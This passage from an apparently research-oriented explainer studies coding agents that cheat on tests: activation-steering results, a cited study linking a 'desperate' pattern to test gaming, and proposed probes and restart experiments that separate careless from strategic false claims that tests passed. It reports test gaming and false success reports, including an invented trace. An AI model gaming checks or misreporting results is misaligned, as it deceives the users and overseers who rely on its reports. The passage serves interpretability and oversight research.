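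| Amount subtracted, relative to the overall size of the activations | Runs that cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 12.5% | 83% |
| 25% | 39% |
| 37.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% |

On a second task, adding the direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%. This is much stronger evidence that the pattern affects cheating than a correlation would be.

With 25% subtracted, the agent still recognised that the tests were contradictory and kept trying honest fixes. With 50% subtracted (the bottom row of the table), the agent repeatedly reported in 13 of 20 runs that the tests had passed, even just after tool output showed that they had failed. Anyone who measured only cheating would choose the 50% setting and miss that the agent could no longer recognise failure.

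The 25% subtraction is about ten times as large as the natural rise before cheating, so the natural rise may have a much smaller effect in an ordinary run. The direction influences cheating, but "task badness" may not be the best name for it. When the researchers split it into parts, the part related to mood reduced cheating the most.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) provides some support from another model. According to The Decoder, a pattern labelled "desperate" grew stronger as Claude kept failing an impossible coding task. Strengthening it made Claude game the tests more often, while strengthening a "calm" pattern made Claude do so less often.

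### A probe reading for the failed test

In the invented trace used earlier, the agent noted in its reasoning that the leap-year test still failed, but claimed in its final message that all the tests had passed. The label, "false report, failure noted", did not specify whether the agent still represented the failure internally when it wrote the message.

A team could train a probe to detect whether an agent registers an unresolved test failure. The labels could come from tool records, so reviewers would not have to judge what each agent had registered. The training runs should include failures that the agent later fixed, or the probe may learn only that the word "failed" appeared earlier. They should also include failures that the agent misread as passes, which the team would need to label separately because the tool record would list them as failures.

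The team would take the reading at the point where the agent writes that all the tests passed, and add it to the existing label.

| Failure mentioned in the chain of thought? | Probe reading | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | False report, failure noted and probably still registered |
| Yes | Low | False report, failure noted earlier |
| No | High | False report, failure possibly registered |
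| No | Low | False report, no sign that the agent noticed |

A high reading in this trace would make it less likely that the agent had lost track of the failure, but it wouldn't show that the agent intended to mislead, because the agent may have dismissed the failure as an older bug.

When the chain of thought doesn't mention the failure, a high probe reading calls for more caution. Suppose there are 1,000 false reports of this kind, and the agent detected the failure in 100 of them. A probe that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest gives 80 correct readings and 90 false alarms, so a high reading is wrong more often than right.

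The team could learn more by restarting the agent just before its final message, slightly strengthening the failure pattern, and checking whether the agent now reports the failed test. If it does, the original message may have been careless. If it still claims success, carelessness is a less likely explanation, provided the change was large enough to have an effect and small enough not to disrupt the agent in other ways.

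To test for strategy, the team could change what the agent expects of its audience, as Smith and colleagues suggest for the dog. The team might restart the run 50 times unchanged and 50 times with a note that the user will rerun every test. If false claims fell from 40 to 5, the agent's honesty would seem to depend on whether the user was likely to find out. But the note might also remind the agent to look at the results again. A third set of 50 restarts, with a reminder to check the results but no mention of the user, would help separate the two explanations.
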